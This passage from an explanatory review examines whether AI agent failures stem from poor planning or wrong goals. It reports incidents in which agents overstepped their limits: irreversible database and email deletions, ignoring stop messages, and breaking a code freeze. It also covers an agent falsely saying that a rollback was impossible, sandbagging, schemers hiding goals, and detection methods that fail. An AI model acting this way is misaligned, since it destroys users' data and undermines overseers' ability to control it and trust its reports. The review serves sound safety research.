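Some failures also fit several labels, or none well. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied MAST to three cases in which groups of agents estimated probabilities. In one, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view, a clear breakdown in communication. In another, later agents accepted weak evidence from earlier ones without checking it, a clear failure of verification. In the third, the agents drifted towards a compromise, and no single type fitted cleanly. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent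 LLM Systems* (2026) allows a failure to have several labels because several causes may interact.

That taxonomy comes only from runs that ended in a wrong answer. This is a sensible way to collect failures, but it makes their causes harder to identify. If agents ignore one another's messages in half of the failed runs and also in half of the successful ones, the ignored messages do little to explain the failures.

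Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, published in April 2025, lists things that could go wrong in existing and future systems. The company's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, worked with staff across the company to produce the list. They used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which people work through a design and ask how each part could fail and what would follow. Because the list doesn't come from a sample of logs, it can't be used to calculate what share of failures each type accounts for.

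Many of the items involve an attacker. *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), a press report on the list, counts at least ten new classes of failure. Its examples include compromised agents, rogue agents inserted into a system, and agents that impersonate legitimate ones. Injected instructions raise separate questions about whose goal an agent is pursuing. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revised the list after a year of red teaming. The revision adds experience of real attacks but still doesn't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use.

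*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* describes another approach, a taxonomy by Greyling (2026) that sorts failures by the scaffold layer where an engineer should fix them. This may be more useful to an engineer than a label such as "reasoning error", but the best place to fix a failure isn't always where it began. For example, a scaffold that requires confirmation before a deletion could prevent an agent from deleting the wrong folder, even if the original error was a misread path.

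### A deleted course platform

*How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), by the software engineer Alexey Grigorev, is one of the most detailed accounts of an agent destroying data, in this case the author's own. On the evening of February 26, 2026, Grigorev writes, he was setting up a new website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services and records the ones it manages in a state file. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he had added the new site to the Terraform setup for an existing course platform, although the agent advised keeping them separate. The platform held two and a half years of students' homework and projects.

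The state file was on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing services as if they didn't exist and started to create new ones. Grigorev noticed, stopped the process, and told the agent to identify and delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied over the old Terraform folder so the agent could use it for comparison.

The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then had trouble deleting the remaining duplicates and said it would run "terraform destroy", a command that removes everything in the state file. It explained that removing the resources through Terraform would be cleaner because Terraform had created them. Grigorev found this logical and let it continue. The command deleted the database, the network and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that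 Grigorev couldn't see and restored the database 24 hours later.

Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new computer. That mistake started the chain of events but by itself produced only duplicates. The deletion also required the agent to swap the state files and then run a command whose effect depended on which file was in place. The agent's reasoning would have been sound for the file it had replaced. The most likely explanation is that the agent held an outdated belief about the state and then ran an irreversible command with no check. Terraform normally lists what it is about to delete and waits for approval, but according to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval.

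Nothing in this account suggests that the agent wanted to remove the platform. It had clear instructions to delete only the duplicates, and its earlier advice would have protected the live services. But the evidence is Grigorev's reconstruction and the agent's stated reason, which may not be the real reason for its choice. Rerunning the session from just before the command, but making the agent read the state file first, would give better evidence.

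A missing check can matter even without a long chain of errors. In April 2026, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, said an agent had deleted the company's production database and backups in a single call, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

### An instruction lost from context

A few days before Grigorev's accident, an agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Yue was using OpenClaw, a scaffold that lets a language model manage email, calendars and other personal accounts. Yue had told the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (Yue's posts, reproduced in Willison, 2026).

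This had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the scaffold replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary so that the text fits in the model's context. Yue wrote that during compaction the agent "lost my original instruction". The agent began deleting emails in bulk, and one of its commands included a comment about trashing everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of emails to keep.

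Yue's own explanation is that the agent lost the instruction during compaction. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* presents this as fact, but the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* says only that Yue believes compaction was responsible. The explanation is plausible because the same instruction had worked with less text. Checking the summary would settle whether the instruction was still there when the agent started deleting.

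Even if Yue is right, compaction doesn't explain everything the agent did. Once the deletions had begun, Yue sent messages from a phone telling the agent to stop, including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW". These messages came after the lost instruction, yet the agent continued until Yue reached the computer it was running on. Perhaps the scaffold didn't pass them to the model while it was running a series of commands, or perhaps the model received them and carried on anyway, which would be harder to reconcile with a right goal.

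Compaction also makes it less clear what having the right goal means. Neither the agent's weights nor Yue's wishes had changed, but the description of those wishes in the agent's context had. The failure was a lapse if the agent was still trying to do what Yue wanted and had forgotten one condition, but if its goal consisted of the instructions in its context, the scaffold had given it a different goal.

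### A broken code freeze

An agent may also act against an instruction it still has. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* quotes the agent afterwards citing a written rule against making changes without explicit permission.

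The agent could cite the rule later, but that doesn't show that the rule was in its context when it ran the command. It said it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. An empty result might well have led it to a false belief about the database, but there is reason to doubt the agent's explanation. It also told Lemkin that a rollback could not recover the data, and the rollback worked when he tried it.

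Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent had been working in development and should never have been able to delete data from the production database. The company then began separating development and production databases automatically. The earlier lack of separation explains why the command could reach live data, but not why the agent issued it. The agent might have misunderstood the state of the system, lost track of the freeze, or treated the freeze as an obstacle to work around. Only the first two would clearly be failures of an agent with the right goal.

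## Do longer reasoning and action make failures less goal-directed?

If an agent has learned a wrong goal, we might expect it to fail the same way each time, as the coin agent did when it kept running to the end of the level. If it has the right goal but loses track of what it is doing, its failures might differ from one run to the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) had models repeat the same tasks many times and measured how much their failures varied between runs. The failures varied more when the models reasoned or acted for longer. But the experiments don't establish that longer reasoning causes the variation, and a system with the right goal can also fail the same way every time.

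### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

The measure uses a standard way of splitting average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

At 0, the system gives the same wrong answer every time. At 1, its average answer is right and all the error is scatter.

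For multiple-choice questions, one can measure error by writing each answer as a list of probabilities, one per option, and adding up the squared differences from the correct list. Suppose two models each answer 60 percent of four-option questions correctly. Model A is always right on six questions out of ten, and on each of the other four it always gives the same wrong answer. Model B has a 60 percent chance of being right on each question and spreads its wrong answers evenly over the other three options.

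| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bias² | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.59 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 73% |

The ratio separates these two models well but can mislead in other cases. Suppose a model chooses only between the right answer and one wrong answer, and is right with probability p. Then bias² is 2(1 − p)², variance is 2p(1 − p), and error-incoherence is simply p. A model that gives the right answer 99 times out of 100 scores 99 percent, although it hardly ever changes its answer. A model that is always wrong and picks evenly among three wrong answers scores only 33 percent. The ratio therefore depends on how often the model is right as well as on how much its wrong answers vary.

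*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by measuring consistency in a way that compares the observed variance with the largest variance possible at the same accuracy.

### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were frontier reasoning models in summer 2025 but are now well behind the best. The models answered graduate-level science questions from GPQA, exam questions from MMLU, and questions about safety, such as how they would feel about being shut down. They also worked as agents on 500 real software problems from SWE-Bench, where unit tests check the result. The researchers collected at least 30 samples for each question or task.

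Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions for every model and kind of task. Accuracy on GPQA fell as reasoning got longer. In the two-answer case above, lower accuracy would reduce error-incoherence, so the arithmetic of that case can't explain the rise.

Harder questions tend to take longer, which could explain the pattern. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the runs on each question at the median length. Accuracy differed little between the longer and shorter runs, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer ones.

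They also changed the length directly, by giving models larger reasoning budgets. On GPQA this improved accuracy and slightly *reduced* error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This result is better evidence about cause and effect than the other comparison, in which the models determined the length of each run. A model may reason for longer because it is already confused, and then the confusion causes the length.

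Separate evidence suggests that a model's early answers can affect how long it reasons. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' values bias their numerical estimates. In Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning was associated with less bias on eight of nine questions. But most models reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold they would consider bad, so the paper warns against concluding that longer reasoning prevents bias.

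On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions but higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones. On the hardest questions, bias and variance both fell with model size, but variance fell more slowly. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but larger Llama 3 models were not more incoherent on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

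Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. They concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. If so, the networks' remaining errors would be good examples of inference-time failure.

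In this experiment, however, the variance must come instead from the 4,096 different starting points, because the networks always chose their most probable output, so the same start would always lead to the same end. Suppose a network always stopped halfway to the minimum. If the starting points were spread evenly around the minimum, the end points would be too, and their average would be exactly at the minimum. The measure would then count all the error as variance, although the network had made the same mistake every time.

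A final experiment tested ensembling, or combining several answers. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged up to 32 at a time. As the theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. Averaging 32 answers would cut error-incoherence from 73 to about 8 percent for Model B in the table, but would not help Model A. Agents can rarely use this remedy for actions in the world, because an action such as deleting a folder can't be repeated and averaged.

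### The dispute over what it means

A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the ratio doesn't measure the total amount of error. If a model's variance is 0.001 and its bias is 0.000001, almost all its error is variance, but this doesn't show that the model is safe. One of the paper's authors replied that this would still be a better position to be in, because any unintended goal the model pursued would not be consistent across copies or over time. The paper deliberately studies the makeup of errors, not their number.

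That reply works only if a wrong goal would show up in the measured errors. Another complaint in the post was that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, systems that hide a wrong goal during testing. The author answered that a schemer would fail through bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true once the schemer acts on its goal. But if it behaves well on a benchmark, the benchmark can measure only its unintentional errors, which may vary from run to run.

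Another objection concerned the small networks trained to imitate an algorithm. They missed the minimum because they couldn't follow the path, and according to the post, bias from inability is different from bias from a propensity to do something else. The author found the distinction unclear, since inability can also produce a consistent tendency. That is a fair point about behaviour, but it means bias alone can't show that a system has a wrong goal.

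Comparing long and short runs on the same question also has a weakness, because the question itself could cause longer runs to produce more varied answers. A question may have plausible short arguments for only one or two of its four answers, but longer ones for all four. Longer runs would then vary more whatever model was answering.

The two sides also disagreed about the effect of model size. The post pointed out that error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions given to Gemma 3. The author replied that two of the three kinds of evidence showed that incoherence clearly increased with intelligence. But those were the experiment with small networks and a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and six people ranked them by coherence. The evidence from language models was mixed.

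The authors accepted some of the criticism. One agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* in the ICLR conference listing states that models become more incoherent as they reason and act for longer. A later version says that their *failures* become more incoherent, and replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence". The revised blog post describes the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as "inconsistent". It adds that the method needs tasks with well-defined targets, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended or hidden goals. The post still presents the link between incoherence and longer reasoning and action as the most robust finding,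 and as one piece of evidence that future failures may look like industrial accidents.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) later reanalysed the raw data. It reports that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend from error-incoherence, and that error-incoherence sometimes gives counterintuitive results. The answer therefore depends heavily on which measure is used.

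### Are newer models consistent?

Graham and colleagues also tested newer models, including Anthropic's Fable, with a different method. They argue that a coherent model may vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference. They therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They sampled each model 20 times per question and had another model sort the answers into positions that no one agent could sincerely hold at the same time.

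The OpenAI and Anthropic models took an average of about 1.06 positions per question. All 20 answers to a question were compatible for 71 to 94 percent of questions, depending on the model. The method flags only glaring contradictions. It also uses short questions without tools, so it doesn't test whether consistency declines over a long task.

Studies of agents find more variation. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested agents repeatedly on 50 tasks. The share of tasks on which an agent's score varied ranged from 18 percent for the model the paper calls GPT-Sol to 46 percent for Sonnet. On a set of 87 tasks, Sonnet's scores hardly changed on most tasks but varied widely on about a quarter of them. An average over all the tasks would hide this variation because the improvements and declines largely cancelled out.

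*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) separates tasks that an agent always fails from those it sometimes completes. Agents tended to take the wrong path consistently on the tasks they always failed. On the tasks they sometimes completed, they gradually drifted away from the sequence of tool calls shared by successful runs. This pattern held for all 11 model families studied, and it suggests that drift, as well as the compounding of small errors, could make failures on long tasks inconsistent. But *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that frontier agents behaved about as consistently on hard tasks as on easy ones. Neither study measured error-incoherence, so they don't settle whether the effect of length persists in newer models.

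### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning also affects how often models fail, which is separate from whether their failures are goal-directed. It usually helps on difficult problems, but *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which it often lowers accuracy. In the simplest, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given some irrelevant mathematics, and asked how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85 to 90 percent as it reasoned longer.

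The researchers either asked for a particular reasoning budget or let models choose how long to reason and compared the shorter and longer answers to each question. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent on its shortest answers to 30 percent on its longest. Its accuracy did not fall like this when the researchers set the budget, so part of the drop may again reflect confused runs going on for longer. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned.

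When requesting a larger reasoning budget lowers accuracy, the result nearly passes the test for an inference-time failure, because less reasoning gives a better answer with the same weights and the same facts in the prompt. However, the budget request slightly changes the prompt.

The extra errors are sometimes systematic. In another task, models predicted students' grades from information about their lives. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which were much less informative. Showing the model some other students' grades largely corrected this, but it also gave the model new information, so the correction doesn't show that the reasoning itself was at fault.

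In the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off less often with more reasoning, but this change in the average need not reflect a stable desire to survive. The share of answers in which it accepted fell from 60 to 47 percent, while o3's rose from 72 to 76 percent. In one set of samples, which Hägele and colleagues chose to publish because it varied so much, Sonnet 4 switched between accepting and objecting to disconnection almost every time they asked.

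Models can also reach the right answer and then abandon it. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut off models' reasoning after each step and made them answer immediately. Across five models that work with images and text, stopping at the first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 percent on average. Most of the failures they examined came from logical errors or misreading the image, and few came from arithmetic.

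No real system could stop this way without knowing the right answer in advance. The method also gives the model many chances to be right by luck. A model guessing at random among four options after each of ten steps would be right at least once 94 percent of the time. Caldarella and colleagues partly answer this objection. Lucky guesses should be more common in multiple choice, but models lost a right answer on only 11 percent of multiple-choice questions, compared with 24 percent of open-ended ones. Simply stopping earlier saved computation but didn't reduce the problem.

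Other work finds that the effect depends on the model and the task. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reported gains that shrank and then turned negative as the reasoning budget grew. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy in some models and made no difference in others. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that extra reasoning didn't reliably help with questions that depend mainly on knowledge.

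### Variance and inference loss

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. These parts resemble learned-goal loss and specification loss, but inference loss can't be equated with variance, because a planner can make the same error every time. For example, a chess program that doesn't use randomness can have the right goal and zero variance, yet sacrifice the same rook whenever it reaches the same position, because of the horizon effect.

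Language models have consistent faults of this kind too. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) had Qwen3-8B choose between an answer it had reached partway through its reasoning and a different final answer. They hid which was which and balanced the order. The model chose the final answer more than 95 percent of the time, and on a test of reasoning about stories, it never chose the earlier answer when only that one was right. The model seems to have a consistent bias in how it evaluates its own work, and nothing suggests that it has a goal of answering wrongly.

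They also looked at questions on which the majority of 20 samples gave a wrong answer. The wrong samples often agreed on a single answer, and this agreement was stronger in larger models and in models trained for reasoning. More samples don't help in such cases. Let p be the chance of a right answer and κ the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular one. With enough independent samples, the most common answer will be right if

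p − κ(1 − p) > 0

and wrong if the left side is negative. Suppose a model is right 40 percent of the time. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over three options, κ is 1/3 and the left side is 0.2, so voting will eventually find the right answer. If they all fall on one option, κ is 1 and the left side is −0.2, so voting will settle on the wrong one.

High variance doesn't prove that the goal is right, either. Graham and colleagues examined models that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on narrow sets of bad examples to study misalignment. They asked one that had learned to write insecure code who it was 20 times. Its answers fell into five incompatible identities, while the original model answered consistently. If a model's goals change like this from one run to the next, its failures will vary even if it pursues each goal competently.

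| | Fails the same way each time | Fails differently each time |
|---|---|---|
| Right goal | A chess program repeats the same sacrifice | A model loses its running total at different points |
| Wrong goal | The coin agent runs past the coin | A model adopts a different unwanted goal in each run |

Repeated runs are more useful when combined with the test that changes only inference. If a majority vote across runs fixes a failure, and the model had the same goal in every run, poor inference caused at least part of the loss. If voting doesn't fix it, the fault could be a wrong goal or a planning error that the model makes every time.

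## Can an observer tell a planning error from a wrong goal?

Suppose a delivery company uses an AI agent to choose a van's route. The inland road takes 25 minutes and the coast road takes 35. The company wants speed, but the agent picks the coast road every day. It may value speed and plan badly, or it may have learned to value scenery and plan well. Both explanations predict the same choice every day, so repeated runs can't show which is correct.

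Suppose the specification was sound, and the inland road is worth 10 to the company and the coast road 6. If the agent takes the coast road, the regret is 4. All of that is inference loss if the agent values speed, and learned-goal loss if it values scenery. An observer can therefore calculate the total loss from the agent's behaviour, but not how much of it comes from each source.

### One policy, many explanations

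Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They considered a machine meant to serve people, which uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer what they want from what they do. People often act against their own preferences because of biases, forgetfulness or false beliefs, so the machine also needs a model of how people turn what they want into actions.

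Armstrong and Mindermann call the link between an agent's goal and its behavior a planner. A reward function R assigns a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each situation, and a policy π gives the action the agent takes in each situation. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so p(R) = π. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy if it produces that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so any difficulty in identifying the goal can't come from a lack of data.

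By Theorem 1, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The van agent's behaviour is therefore compatible with valuing speed, scenery or even collisions, given a suitable planner. The theorem also states that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. An observer who wants to learn the reward has to assume something about the planner.

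Three of the compatible pairs are especially simple, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

- **The indifferent planner with an empty reward.** The agent values nothing, and its planner returns π regardless. The van agent takes the coast road because that is what it does.
- **The greedy planner with a made-to-measure reward.** The reward is 1 for whatever action π chooses and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The van agent wants to take the coast road for its own sake and succeeds perfectly.
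- **The reversed planner with the reversed reward.** The reward is −1 for whatever π chooses and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. The van agent hates the coast road and always does what it hates.

Watching the agent in more situations rules out some pairs of planner and goal, but never all the wrong ones. Suppose the city opens a tunnel that is fast and ugly, and the agent starts using it. The agent can't be a perfect planner that values only scenery, but it could still value scenery and misjudge the tunnel. If we knew the agent planned perfectly, watching it in enough different environments could in principle reveal its reward, up to harmless changes of scale, but this method fails when we don't know how the agent plans.

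Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that any policy a helpful machine follows has, under some reward function, at least half the worst possible regret. The machine can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour.

These proofs require only a policy that maps situations to actions, so the agent need not be human. A situation can include the agent's whole history. A language model with fixed weights is such a policy, with its context as the situation and its next output as the action. If the model samples its outputs at random, the situation can also include the random numbers.

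### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Let K be the complexity of the simplest pair compatible with π. A program for that pair can be extended by a few lines that apply the planner to the reward, obtain π, and build the indifferent planner from it. So:

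K(indifferent planner, empty reward) ≤ K + c

Here c is the length of the extra lines, which is small in any reasonable programming language. The same argument applies to the other two degenerate pairs, so all three are close to the simplest possible explanation. Including running time in the measure doesn't change this.

Reversal also works on sensible pairs, which causes a further problem. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), and the pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R). For example, (p, R) might describe an agent that wants fast deliveries and plans fairly well, while (−p, −R) describes an agent that wants slow deliveries and plans as if it wanted fast ones. The two descriptions differ in length by little more than two minus signs.

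Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the pair people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to include many details about human biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. One objection is that a complex pair can still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, if the brain works that way. Another objection is that the argument seems to imply that simplicity can't help physicists find the laws of nature, because one could always replace the laws with a list of everything that happens.

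The conjecture is also doubtful for some AI systems. A chess program's code contains an evaluation function and a search procedure as separate parts, so the natural pair may be close to the shortest description. But the reversed pair is about as short, so even if the conjecture is false, simplicity alone can't identify the goal.

People often agree when they judge one another's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, almost everyone assumes that agents tend to do what serves their goals, which rules out the reversed planner. This assumption is sensible for a trained system too, but no amount of observed behaviour could establish it.

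### Evidence beyond ordinary behaviour

Besides watching an agent work, developers can change its instructions, train it further, give it more time, examine its internal activity and read its reasoning. The table applies each of these methods to the van agent.

| Evidence | What it could show | What the observer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Told to arrive as early as possible, the agent takes the inland road, so it was able to find the fast route | The prompt made its task clearer and didn't give it a new goal |
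| Fine-tuning | One example of a fast trip is enough to change its choice everywhere, so it probably already knew how to find fast routes | The training revealed an ability and neither taught it nor changed the goal |
| More compute | After more planning, it switches to the inland road, so its planning was at fault | Extra planning serves the goal it already has |
| Internal activations | Its internal map shows the inland road as closed, so it acted on a false belief | The probe reads information that the agent uses |
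| Stated plan | It writes that the coast road is faster, which is a mistake about speed | The stated reason is the real one |

Theorem 1 covers prompts and stated plans, because a complete policy already includes the agent's response to every prompt and every word of its reasoning. They can help tell a planning error from a wrong goal only under assumptions like those in the table's last column. Fine-tuning and extra compute change the system, and probes examine how it produces its behaviour, so all three use information beyond the original policy. The test that changes only inference relies on the assumption listed in the table's compute row.

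Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to illustrate the value of looking inside an agent. Alice has a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have taken his confidence as a sign that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites here, and Alice is rational on either account. If Alice were a program, reading the code would show whether it estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when those chances were high or low. But the reader must be confident that a variable named "probability of winning" represents that probability. The variables in a neural network don't come with names, so researchers have to work out what they represent.

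### Separating ability from effort

A system may fail at a task because it lacks an ability, or because it has the ability and doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the difference. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as:

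GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did badly, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height. The researchers first had the model estimate a single block's height as a separate task, and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well during the tower task.

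With five blocks, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and the best possible tower averages 17.5 cm. Suppose a model's measuring ability would let it average 17.2 cm, but its towers average only 16.1 cm. Its score is (16.1 − 15) / (17.2 − 15) = 0.5, so it achieved half the improvement over chance that it was capable of.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The length of the context didn't explain the drop in performance.

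A model could also score high on goal-directedness without performing a task perfectly. In one task, models had to plan and then build two equal towers while 20 percent of their actions were replaced by random ones, and none performed perfectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high on goal-directedness because they built about as well in the full task as in a separate test of building. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect in the separate test but did no better than the others in the full task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

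Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model still performed far below what its abilities would have allowed.

These results don't show why the models left some of their ability unused. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. One reading was 11.32 cm, which must have been at least 1.32 cm too high. The model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it didn't, and it built a poor tower. Perhaps it had a competing goal, since Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may train models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly. Or perhaps its goal was the best result, but it underestimated how much another measurement would help, which would be an inference-time failure.

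The method also depends on the model understanding how the smaller tasks fit together. If it doesn't, a low score may reflect poor planning instead of low effort. Judging from the logs, models nearly always seemed to understand this, though in three of the four main tasks some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

### Reading an agent's beliefs

If researchers could read an agent's beliefs, they could check whether an action that looks wrong makes sense given those beliefs. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model had to reach a goal square in a grid with walls, moving one square at a time, and its prompt contained the full map. They trained a probe to reconstruct the map from the model's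 internal activity. The probe correctly identified the contents of about 70 percent of squares, and usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions.

Arghal and colleagues then found that, on average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. If so, those failures resemble the deleted-folder case.

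The figure needs a comparison with chance. In an open part of the grid, two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal, so even an unrelated map would make some wrong moves look right. The share was 88.4 percent in grids with few walls but 37.4 percent in mazes, where fewer moves are right by luck. On average, the model's moves also matched the real grid somewhat better than they matched the decoded map, which is surprising if the decoded map shows how the model represented the grid. The researchers suggest that forcing the probe to choose one square for the model and one for the goal hid the model's uncertainty. The match improved when they allowed several candidate squares, but allowing more candidates makes a match more likely for any map.

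There is also little evidence that the model used the information the probe read. Changing the internal activity at a single layer had no effect on the model's moves. Changes affected the moves only when made across all layers at once and at certain points in the text. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, changing the activity that represented the plan often changed the moves.

In another experiment, the researchers added a key to the grid but no door for it to open. The model picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Its moves fit both a weak learned goal of collecting keys and a distraction that disrupts its planning towards the right goal, as we would expect from Theorem 1.

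### Underperforming on purpose

The ambiguity between a planning error and a wrong goal is more serious if a system benefits from it. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, for example to avoid restrictions that a high score would trigger. A sandbagging system has a wrong goal and plans well, but it behaves like a system with the right goal that plans badly.

Sandbagging defeats several of the methods above. If a model measured blocks badly on purpose in both the separate test and the full task, the researchers would underestimate its ability, and it could receive a goal-directedness score of 1. A sandbagging model could also do better when testers gave it more time, which would make its earlier failures look like poor planning. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because it is defined relative to the model's true capability, which the testers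 may not know. The paper instead tests for a propensity to sandbag by adding a note to some questions that describes them as a test of dangerous capabilities. This method doesn't show whether a model sandbagged on any real evaluation.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could tell which models were underperforming. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to score below their ability on certain tests. Without training the models further, a second team classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly. Random guessing would have classified two or three correctly on average.

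Training was still the most useful method. Training a deliberately underperforming model on a single correct answer from the test consistently restored its full performance. One example can hardly teach a model a new subject, so the model must already have had the ability. But the same training sometimes also improved models that weren't underperforming on purpose. A sudden improvement therefore shows that a model had unused ability, but not that it was underperforming on purpose. Probes of internal activity detected deception in one of the deliberately underperforming models but also raised false alarms.

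These models were imperfect stand-ins for models that really sandbag, because the first team had trained them directly to underperform, so they didn't have to reason about a hidden goal. If a model did reason about one, its plan might appear in its written reasoning, or it might resist attempts to restore its performance. With so few models and one investigating team, the experiment can't give a general detection rate.

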